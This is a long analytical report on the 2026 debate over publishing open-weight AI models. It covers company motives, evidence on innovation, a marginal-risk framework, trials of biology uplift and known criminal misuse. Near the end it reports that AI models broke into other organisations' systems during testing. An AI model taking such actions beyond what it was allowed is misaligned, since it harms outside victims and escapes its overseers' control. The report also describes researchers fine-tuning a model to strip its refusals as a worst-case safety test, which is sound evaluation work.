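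The campaign spending may also have had little effect. The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

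### Are the safety reasons a pretext?

The best evidence of a company's sincerity about safety is how it behaves when safety and profit conflict. Anthropic's support for chip controls and action against distillation is poor evidence of its motives, because both measures would weaken its Chinese competitors as well as address the dangers Amodei describes. Mishcon de Reya adds that Anthropic sells to the US government and objects only to powerful AI in the wrong state's hands. The firm writes that this position may be sound American policy but isn't a safety argument.

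Other decisions are better evidence of Anthropic's motives. In February 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted the company after a dispute over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to allow those uses, and so gave up government business and good relations with the administration. The Massachusetts bill it supported would have subjected it to regular tests and possible penalties. Amodei also publicly rejected a ban on Chinese models, although only after several days of criticism. Such a ban would be the simplest way to get rid of cheap competitors if that were the company's main aim.

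Senior staff at Google and Meta signed the petition even though their employers had signed the open-weights letter. Their signatures show that senior people at competing laboratories share Anthropic's fear of uncontrolled AI progress, but not that they want limits on open weights.

The evidence doesn't support calling Anthropic's safety reasons a pretext, though it also doesn't prove that the company ignores its commercial interests. A company can sincerely believe in a rule that also helps it. OpenAI is harder to judge, because it signed the letter, endorsed the petition and warned about distillation while its president paid for a campaign against stricter rules. Axios describes Altman as trying to occupy both sides of the divide, which fits a company that doesn't want to commit to either.

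### The same test for the letter's signatories

The companies that signed the letter also stand to gain from what they asked for. Two of Nvidia's big customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are developing alternatives to its chips, and open models could bring it many new customers in their place (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Nvidia would lose sales under the chip controls that Amodei wants, and the letter doesn't mention chip exports.

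Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn money by hosting other companies' models, and all three were in talks with Moonshot about K3. Together AI, Fireworks and Baseten, which already offered K3, also signed. Replit builds its coding product on other companies' models and wants them to be cheap. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could apply price pressure that everyone in the industry would welcome.

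Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Mistral and Black Forest Labs, both of which publish weights and signed the letter. The firm had already made a case for openness in April in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, where Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argued that open tools were likely to become the basis for start-ups' AI development. If they are right, the firm's other start-ups will save money too.

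The evidence of lobbying is stronger here than for the supposed campaign to ban open models, because the signatories published their request. They would fail Sacks's test as easily as Anthropic does. Weak rules that companies obtain against the public interest can also be a form of capture.

It is harder to say whether the signatories believe their public reasons. Forlini doubts much of the talk about democracy and American leadership, though she thinks some of the concern is genuine. OpenAI and Google signed even though they mainly sell closed models and would gain from less competition. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. OpenAI had to work closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Signing also required little, since the letter commits nobody to publish any weights.

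### Why a motive doesn't settle the argument

Almost any position in this dispute benefits whoever holds it, so self-interest can't be used to tell which position is right. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in 1983, using the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they gained customers when the shops were closed. The bootleggers' profits explain part of the laws' political success, but judging whether the laws did any good would require looking at their effect on drinking.

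Anthropic's revenue doesn't affect whether a novice could use an open-weight model to make a pathogen, which experiments can test. Nvidia's chip sales also don't determine whether open models help companies fix security flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.

Both sides concede some points against their own interest, and a reader can accept these with more confidence than the claims each side makes in its own favour. The letter's signatories admit that a developer loses control of published weights, although this weakens their case. Amodei admits that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses, although his company faces that competition.

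A company's motives matter more when outsiders cannot check its claims. Only Anthropic can see the account data behind its accusations of distillation, and only the cloud companies know how much they expect to earn from hosting open models. In such cases, a company's interests are a good reason to ask for independent evidence, but not to assume that the claim is false.

Companies' interests also matter in deciding how models are tested. A small change in the capability threshold could exempt a competitor's model or block it, and Mishcon de Reya argues that AI companies should not set the thresholds alone. The standards body that Hassabis proposes would have federal oversight, but the companies whose models it tested would fund it. Its independence would depend on whether those companies could choose the tests or withhold funding after a result they disliked.

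## The argument that openness speeds innovation

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter on open weights base much of their case on the history of software. Nvidia and the other signatories recall that early open-source programmers rejected the idea that software would improve only if companies kept tight control of their code. They say that the United States faces a similar choice about AI. Their argument depends on four claims:

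- Public weights let more people experiment.
- Some of those people make products or discoveries that the original developer would not have made.
- Others can build on the results, so the gains spread.
- The gains are larger than the loss if free copies discourage companies from training new models.

The evidence is best for the first claim and gets thinner further down the list.

### Who gets to experiment

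Many people experiment with published models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found large family trees, in which people had fine-tuned models that others had already fine-tuned.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's download records to track how participation changed. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights, came out in August 2022. Models of its type then rose from under 1% of downloads to 20%, and online communities and unaffiliated developers took a growing share. The timing suggests that the release helped, but the study describes a trend without a comparison group. Four of its nine authors work at Hugging Face, which benefits from interest in open models.

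Meta's release of LLaMA in February 2023 offers another before-and-after comparison. Publication records and GitHub data show a significant increase in language-model researchers' activity after the release. *Position* (2025), which argues that frontier developers should be required to publish small models, calls LLaMA a natural experiment and counts about 15,800 citations and more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies. But ChatGPT had come out less than three months before LLaMA and was already drawing people into the field. A count of papers that used LLaMA also doesn't show how many would have been written with another model.

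Free weights are also less useful to people without the computers to run them, which is why Amodei objected that open models only partly spread power (Fortune, 2026). Evidence for his point comes from *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, in which Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) identified the models used in 74,029 papers on language processing. They used the Gini index to measure how unevenly institutions used each type of model. The index is 0 if every institution has an equal share of the use and close to 1 if one institution has nearly all of it. In 2026 it was 0.82 to 0.83 for closed models and small open-weight models, but 0.90 for open-weight models with more than 70 billion parameters.

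Dong and colleagues also found that richer countries used open-weight models more. In countries where the share of papers using them was 10 percentage points higher, GDP per person was 20% to 33% higher, depending on the year. The use of closed models was least strongly linked to wealth, probably because API customers don't need expensive hardware. These are correlations, but they suggest that poorer researchers can sometimes use a model more easily through an API than by downloading a large one. Companies that host open-weight models can also offer them through APIs.

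### What independent builders add

A model usually needs other software around it, often called a harness, to become a product such as a coding assistant. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that a closed developer will build only a limited number of harnesses, while anyone can build one for an open-weight model. But anyone with an API account can also build a harness for a closed model, and many start-ups do.

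Economists found that after ChatGPT came out, start-up formation rose by about 20% in industries more exposed to generative AI, relative to less exposed ones. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison alone, because general economic conditions affected both groups. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of open and closed models, but ChatGPT was closed, so entrepreneurs didn't need its weights to start using AI.

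Independent builders have a clearer advantage when they change the model itself. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, tested more than 2,000 versions of four small open-weight models. The most popular version of Llama 3.1 8B solved 83.2% of a set of school maths problems, while the best little-known version solved 96.0% and cost no more to run. For Mistral 7B, the equivalent scores were 40.6% and 80.7%. A modified Qwen model with 3 billion parameters almost matched the popular version with 7 billion.

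These gains are probably somewhat inflated. Picking the top scorer from hundreds of models favours those that happened to do well on the chosen questions, and some people may have trained their versions on similar problems. The improvements also reach few users. Kahana and colleagues report that about 30 of the two million models on Hugging Face (0.0015%) account for 95% of downloads. More than 90% of the overlooked models had no documentation of what they were good at.

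Smaller contributions sometimes spread more easily. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, found that members' improvements were usually small but added up. For example, members pooled their tests of compressed models, which helped others judge how far they could shrink a model before its answers got worse. One contributor built PocketPal, an app that runs models on a phone, and published its code after seeing the interest in it. A company that charges for API requests has little reason to make such an app.

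### Research that needs the weights

The strongest support for the claim that openness produces new knowledge comes from experiments that researchers cannot run through an API. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that a closed model is enough for showing that a model can do something at all, or for suggesting a solution that the researcher can then check, but not for studying the mechanism inside the model.

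Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". She runs the model on that phrase and on "The key to the cabinet", and records the values it computes each time. Then she copies some of the values from the second run into the first. If the model now continues with "is", those values help it track whether the subject is singular or plural.

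Open weights can also make experiments easier to repeat. Researchers tested whether the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could tell if a number was prime. According to Michaelov and colleagues, performance varied by up to 60% between the versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can run the test on them again. With an open-weight model, the researchers could have kept a copy and given it to anyone who doubted the result.

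Of the papers Dong and colleagues studied that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% relied on at least one version that its developer had marked for retirement. By June 2026, 34.3% relied on at least one that had been shut down, and for 1,348 papers, all the closed models they used from these companies had been. The conclusions of those 1,348 papers may still be right, and other researchers can test them on newer models, but researchers can't rerun the original experiments through any official service.

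Closed developers could solve much of this by keeping old versions available for years and letting researchers choose which version they use. Michaelov and colleagues know of none that promises to do so. Even if one did, researchers could not tell whether an answer came from the model or from something the provider had added, such as hidden instructions or a filter.

Researchers may need the training data as well as the published weights to answer some questions, such as whether a model learned a fact or worked it out. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

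Most of this research also uses small models. In the papers Dong and colleagues examined, the median open-weight model had 8 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's size. Researchers could therefore get much of the benefit of openness from developers that publish modest models and keep their best ones private, roughly as *Position* proposes. The main drawback is that a finding about a small model may not hold for a much larger one.

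Much of the growth in scientists' use of open-weight models came from the spread of Chinese models among Chinese researchers, so it is not a reliable measure of how much researchers value reproducibility. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* found that, among papers using a single model family, researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight one. They accounted for 44% of the increase since 2023 but wrote only about a quarter of the papers in the 2026 sample.

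### Private use by hospitals, banks and governments

Some organisations need the privacy of a local model. *TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025), a guide for researchers in public administration, notes that work with sensitive data, such as health records protected by US law, often requires a model on local servers. A bank with customer accounts or a government with classified files may have the same need. Brookings adds that machines that can't wait for a distant server to respond, such as a search-and-rescue drone steering around obstacles, also need a local model.

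Closed developers can meet some of this demand through contracts that restrict how they use a customer's data, and governments buy closed models too. Open weights matter most to organisations whose rules forbid any outside processing of their data, or that don't trust a foreign supplier to keep the service running.

These uses benefit the organisations themselves but give less support to the claim that gains spread. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records may be unable to publish it, because the model could reveal patient information. The open-weights letter promises that organisations will own the value they create with open models. That appeals to businesses but gives other people less to build on.

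### Where the comparison with software breaks down

In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) make a strong case for comparing open-source AI with open-source software. They credit open-source software with more than $8 trillion in economic benefits and argue that Linux and Android kept Microsoft and Apple from dominating their markets. They say that AI changes none of this. They also quote a programmers' saying, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

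The saying describes how people improve code. A user reads the program, finds the faulty line and proposes a replacement. The maintainers can see exactly what would change, test it and add it to the official version, which others receive when they update. A model's weights can't be corrected line by line in this way. Fine-tuning changes a huge number of weights at once, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the model has improved.

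In *From OSS to Open Source AI*, Ye and Zhou (2026) compared about 1.4 million software projects on GitHub with a similar number of model projects on Hugging Face.

| | Software | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of recorded changes | 1,464 | 11 |
| Median number of recorded changes | 24 | 2 |
| Most common subject of discussion | Bug reports, 43% | Problems using the model, 40% |
| Second most common | Suggested improvements, 28% | Reports of performance, 22% |

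When an organisation published a model, only about 1% of the people who changed it came from outside the organisation and Hugging Face. For comparison, Ye and Zhou cite earlier research in which outsiders made 56.7% of the changes to company-owned software.

The contrast is real but probably smaller than the gap between these figures, since the 1% is a share of people and the 56.7% is a share of changes. The software projects were also more popular, with a median of 16 "stars" from users, while the models averaged less than one "like". Some company-owned software also depends very little on outsiders, as PyTorch did under Meta.

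Ye and Zhou's interviews with ten practitioners help explain the difference. One said that separate groups can't work on different layers of a model, as they could on parts of a program. Chance also affects training, so an outsider may be unable to reproduce an improvement. People do combine fine-tuned models by averaging their weights, but they have to test the result to find out what it has lost.

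*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warned that the benefits of open-source software would not carry over neatly to AI, partly because users may never install a corrected model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a closed provider can fix its model for everyone at once. But users may also never install fixes to ordinary downloaded programs, so this is a poor reason to treat weights differently from code.

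The comparison works better for the software around models than for their weights. Programmers can read and repair PyTorch or vLLM as they would other software, and developers of closed models benefit too. With weights, people mostly make their own versions of a model and share knowledge about how to use it. In Ye and Zhou's data, outsiders made up about 91% of the participants in discussions about organisations' models but changed almost none of those models.

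### Who pays for the next model

Programmers can work on open-source projects unpaid in their spare time, but somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity that train a model. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), by a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, raises the question of where that money will come from. He supports much of the case for openness and admits that his own research depends on open models.

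Publishing a model's weights can be good for society and bad for the company that made it. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and nothing to run. If the developer sells access, customers get $200 million of value and pay $150 million for it. If the developer publishes the weights, users get $300 million of value, but the developer earns only $60 million from hosting. After the cost of training, society gains $200 million from the open model and $100 million from the closed one. But the developer loses $40 million by publishing the weights, while it would have made $50 million by selling access. It may not train another model unless it has some other reason to.

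In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) built an economic model in which developers choose how open to be and other companies choose which AI model to build on, and fitted it to data from Hugging Face. They estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. In their account, long-term gains make up the difference, because a developer can learn from what others do with its model and make the next one better.

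This estimate relies heavily on the assumption that companies correctly judge the benefits of publishing, because Jamison and Yu inferred the long-term gains from companies' decisions to publish and did not measure the learning directly. Publicity, state support or misjudgement could explain some of those decisions. The learning may also be limited, because people who run a model on their own machines don't have to tell its developer anything. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) points out that user feedback typically stays within each platform, which helps closed developers most.

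Jamison and Yu also describe theoretical work in which openness helps rivals so much that companies invest less and society ends up worse off. There is evidence, too, that companies are reluctant to publish their better models. By one estimate, a model that scores 10 points above the best existing open model, on a 100-point scale, is 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open.

Free copies could discourage closed developers too, especially if the copies rely on distillation, because the closed companies would then pay for advances that their competitors give away. But there is little sign so far that this has slowed them. Lambert, who supports open models, writes in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that the top few laboratories are improving as fast as ever. They might have improved faster without open competitors, but nobody can observe that.

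The claim that the gains from openness exceed the losses remains unproven. It is most convincing for an existing model without dangerous capabilities, because the training money is already spent and each additional user costs only the computing needed to run the model. It is weaker as a general rule for all future models, because companies will consider the rule when they decide what to train.

### Faster use and faster progress at the frontier

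Critics of the innovation argument say that closed laboratories make most of the important advances and open developers follow. Open models' remaining lag and the history of reasoning models largely support the critics on capability. Lambert adds that many of the most impressive improvements in closed models don't seem to show up in public benchmarks, so the scores may understate the closed models' lead.

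But open developers can contribute without being first to a capability. Closed developers use published research and shared software, and seldom disclose how much they rely on either. An open model released three months after a closed one can also be the first that a hospital may legally use or a small company can afford. Lambert, who builds open models, expects the total value created around them to exceed that of the closed laboratories but to be spread across many more companies, according to Interconnects.

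Wide use of language models doesn't necessarily speed up discovery. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) looked for changes in scientific writing after language models appeared and found that their effect on research as a whole was still limited. The paper covers language models in general, not just open ones, and a few major discoveries would barely show up in a measure based on writing. Still, its findings are a reason to be careful with arguments that infer scientific progress directly from download counts.

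*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields on long-term US government bonds moved in opposite directions after releases of open and closed models. Investors may expect the two kinds of model to affect the economy differently. But this reading assumes that release dates are unrelated to anything else that moves the bond market, and it doesn't show which kind of model leads to more innovation.

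People also disagree about whether faster progress at the frontier is desirable. Those who signed the petition on pacing AI development see a hospital using last year's model as a benefit, but may see a new competitor in the race to build a stronger one as harmful.

If free copies make frontier training less profitable and companies do less of it, as the incentive objection holds, someone who wants frontier development to slow down would count that in favour of openness. But publishing a strong model also gives more companies a starting point and pressures the leaders to stay ahead. There is no reliable estimate of which effect is larger.

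## The argument that openness increases misuse

Even the companies that signed the July 2026 letter on open weights admit that a developer has no control over weights after publishing them. Critics of open release add that some people will use a powerful model to do serious harm, and that publishing the weights removes the best chance of stopping them. Their argument has four premises:

- A model can give people real uplift, which means that it increases their ability to cause serious harm.
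- Publishing the weights ends the developer's ability to monitor how people use the model and to withdraw it.
- People who intend harm will use it.
- They could not have got the same help elsewhere.

Few people dispute that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei gave this as his reason for thinking that open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones. People disagree mostly about how much models help with misuse and whether those who misuse them could get that help anyway.

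### The marginal risk framework

The standard that both sides now argue over comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add to what people could already do with closed models, web searches and other tools. A model that repeats what Wikipedia says about a virus adds very little. An analysis of marginal risk has six steps:

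1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

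Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They judged those studies insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk to society, but did not call them wrong.

They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. They judged it low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They knew of no evidence that attackers had used open models this way. They made that judgement in February 2024, and the models can now do more. Kimi K3, for example, has completed a simulated attack on a company network.

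The 25 authors included staff from Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all publish models. But the framework doesn't automatically favour openness, as the case of sexual images shows. The authors also say it can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers.

Any estimate of how much openness increases misuse depends heavily on the alternative an analyst chooses for comparison. The analyst could compare publishing a model with not releasing it, or with selling access to it through an API. For the second comparison, the analyst has to ask how well the API's safeguards work in practice.

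### How the same release can be harmful or harmless

Marginal harm can come from extra attempts or from a higher success rate. If A₀ and s₀ are the number of attempts and the success rate without the release, A₁ and s₁ are the same quantities with it, and D is the average damage from a success, then:

Marginal harm = [(A₁ − A₀) × s₁ + A₀ × (s₁ − s₀)] × D

Suppose criminals attempt an attack 100 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage. The release of a new open-weight model then raises the number of attempts to 150 and the success rate to 4%. The 50 extra attempts bring two more successes, and the higher success rate brings another two from the original 100. The release therefore adds $40 million of damage a year. If its benefits are worth $30 million a year, the release does more harm than good.

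If a comparable model is already public, criminals already make 140 attempts and succeed 4% of the time, and the new model adds only ten more. The benefits are smaller too, because start-ups and hospitals already have something similar.

| | No comparable model is public | A comparable model is public |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 100, rising to 150 | 140, rising to 150 |
| Success rate | 2%, rising to 4% | 4%, unchanged |
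| Extra successes a year | 4 | 0.4 |
| Marginal harm | $40 million | $4 million |
| Benefit | $30 million | $10 million |
| Better to publish? | No | Yes |

These numbers are invented, but they show how two people can agree about what a model can do and still disagree about publishing it.

The formula also explains why so much of the debate concerns biology. If a biological attack would do $1 trillion of damage, a release that raises the yearly chance of one by 1 in 10,000 adds $100 million a year in expected damage. No practical experiment could directly measure so small a change in probability.

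### When small additions mount up

A series of releases can add a lot of risk even if each adds only a little. Suppose ten developers publish models one after another, and each model adds $4 million in yearly damage over the one before. A regulator who blocks only releases that add more than $5 million would let all ten through, though together they would add $40 million. The same regulator would have blocked the single release in the first column of the table, which adds the same amount.

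The benefits add up as well, so the total harm might be worth accepting. But nobody following this rule would ever have compared it with the total benefit. A regulator could avoid the problem by also comparing each model with what was public on a fixed earlier date.

Developers already use marginal risk in this way. The American start-up Reflection AI published its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. This rating means that Beam doesn't materially expand the threat relative to comparable open-weight models, including Kimi K3.

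One of the company's tests covered practical knowledge of laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. Beam came first among 13 open-weight models with 61%, but four others scored at least 60%, so it added almost nothing to what was available. All 13 scored well above 31%, which the test's makers say is enough to beat the typical expert. By Reflection AI's standard, those high scores matter less than Beam's tiny lead over the other models.

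The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports comparing models with existing tools but notes that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. It adds that a comparison at release can't establish how much harm will follow, partly because people will keep fine-tuning the model.

### Do models help people with biology?

The best way to measure uplift is to give some people a model and the internet, give others only the internet, and compare how they do. Early trials found little uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI study of 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage on questions about creating biological threats. The difference was not statistically significant, so chance could easily explain it. The think tank RAND found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans that teams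 wrote with and without a model.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments and worked on problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use 2025 models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores for comparison, novices with models scored higher than experts without them.

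The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the participants weren't getting everything they could from them. They also knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried, but effort alone is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

Answering questions about biology is easier than doing laboratory work. Early in 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether such knowledge helps novices in a laboratory. The trial took place at the research organisation Active Site between June and August 2025.

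The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked for eight weeks on tasks that modelled parts of producing a virus. Half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Of the 77 people with access to the models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without access (6.6%).

This is weak evidence that models make no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

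Other measures suggest a modest benefit. People with access to models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have had no effect, but they probably didn't triple the success rate.

| Trial | Published | Participants | Task | Effect of having a model |
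|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 100 | Questions about creating threats | Mild at most, not significant |
| RAND | 2024 | 15 teams | Written attack plans | Not significant |
| Anthropic | 2024 | 30 experts | Mixed questions | Not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | 57 novices | Problems on a computer | 4.16 times more accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | Not significant; pooled estimate 1.4 times |

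The sample sizes for RAND and Anthropic come from a comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

### Skill, materials and newer models

Sceptics take the laboratory result as a sign that high test scores overstate the danger. A novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and a chatbot can't teach someone to handle cells the way a demonstration can. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial also provided a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find.

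But lack of skill explains less of the result than it first seemed to. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth colleague, November 2026) re-examines the participants' chats and notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose components on a computer before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made poor practical skill look like the problem.

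According to the notebooks, however, 27 of the 60 people who had ordered materials used the wrong components in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 who still had any chance of success in the practical part, 12 (41%) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice at the planning stage, and the 2026 models that the researchers checked no longer made several of those mistakes. But nobody has repeated the trial with the newer models, so it is unknown how much they would help in a laboratory.

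Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to causing harm needs only basic laboratory skills. They and their co-authors work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also took part in the notebook study and in Zhang and colleagues' trial. They have long experience of laboratory work, but their claim is an expert judgement that they haven't tested on novices.

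Automation could also reduce the need for skill. Scientists in Shanghai have built a laboratory in which AI agents turn written requests into experiments. People still had to set it up, prepare its supplies and deal with breakdowns. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that the work doesn't show that a novice could use such a laboratory to do something dangerous.

Studies of novices may also understate the risk, because people with training can ask better questions and spot more of a model's mistakes. In tests that Anthropic reported in 2026, PhD-level biologists with access to a model averaged 0.64 on a planning task, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, although none of the plans was fully workable.

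The older findings of no uplift are therefore out of date for planning and analysis done on a computer. For laboratory work, the best evidence still shows a small and uncertain effect, but the models tested are more than a year old.

The effect of a given uplift on the risk of an attack is harder to estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. That is an informed guess, and in a survey that accompanied the Active Site trial, experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the people with models to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure.

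### Tests of open-weight models

Most of these trials used closed models, so they show what AI can help people do but not how much a particular open release would add. OpenAI tried to estimate that for gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. To find the worst case, researchers led by Eric Wallace acted as a skilled, well-funded attacker might. They fine-tuned the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then trained it to be as good at biology and hacking as they could.

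Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. In biology, it added only slightly to what existing open-weight models could do. OpenAI took these results as support for publishing the weights.

The method was sound, because people who download a model can fine-tune it in the same way. But the assessment had no human participants, and OpenAI was assessing its own product. The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring now. Novices in Zhang and colleagues' study did far better on computer tasks with a set of models that included o3, so a model somewhat weaker than o3 can still give real help.

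In a test of Beam, Reflection AI gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to write a plan for a dangerous piece of laboratory work. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the K3 users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for K3 users, but one K3 user, who scored 56, accounted for most of the difference.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't show this, because it had no comparison group without AI. The many zeros do suggest that most novices would make no progress in five hours. But one high score among ten people is compatible with a true rate of such scores anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, and high scores are the ones that matter for security. Beam's refusals may also have held its users back, and someone with the weights could try to remove those refusals before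 using the model. Reflection AI calls the study small and treats it as only one piece of evidence.

Government evaluations of Chinese models have focused on what the models can do by themselves. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 and described its safeguards and security as mixed. A hacker could therefore have got similar help from Claude in February, but through an account that Anthropic could monitor and close. By June, anyone with enough computing power could get it from GLM-5.2 in private. The marginal risk of releasing GLM-5.2 depends heavily on how well that monitoring prevented misuse.

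### What criminals have done so far

The clearest documented harm from open weights comes from image generators. People had long used photo-editing software to make fake sexual images, and by 2020 a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models made this easier because one person could fine-tune a model to depict a particular victim and share it with people who had no technical skill. They cite several real cases. A closed developer can block such requests, but users can easily get around the protections on a downloaded model.

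The public evidence on language models is thinner. In 2023 criminals advertised WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails, which its seller said was built on an open-weight model from EleutherAI. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which used gpt-oss-20b to write its attack code. The program was a prototype by researchers at New York University. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, June 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 had matched leading American models in two companies' security tests at about half the running cost. The article warned about what hackers could do but did not document any crimes.

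Some of the best-documented attacks used Claude, a closed model. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. That November it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and had broken into a few.

Counts of published cases don't measure how much misuse involves open models and how much involves closed ones. Anthropic found these cases because it could see what its customers were doing. If the same criminals had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would have had nothing to report. Criminals may well have preferred Claude in 2025 because it was more capable, but these cases aren't enough to establish that criminals prefer closed models.

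Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against taking this as proof of safety. The absence of such misuse is some evidence of safety, because a catastrophe would be hard to miss, but it is weak evidence about newer models that can do things the older ones couldn't.

### How much control closed developers have

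Defenders of open models reply that keeping weights private gives less protection than it appears to. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues point out that customers allowed to fine-tune a closed model may also be able to weaken its safeguards.

Closed developers can also lose track of their own models. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and Anthropic's models attacked three other organisations. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), both companies discovered these incidents only days or weeks later. The delays are a reason to doubt that closed developers would notice every misuse quickly, although the incidents weren't themselves misuse, since no criminal was involved.

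Someone could also steal a closed model's weights. The leak of Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023 shows how quickly restricted weights can become public. But a government or criminal group that stole a frontier model would have more reason to keep it secret, and far fewer people would have it than if the developer had published the weights.

These replies narrow the difference between open and closed models but do not remove it. A closed developer that discovers an attack can ban the attacker, improve its filters and, if necessary, withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can ask download sites and hosting companies for help, but can do nothing about copies that people already have.

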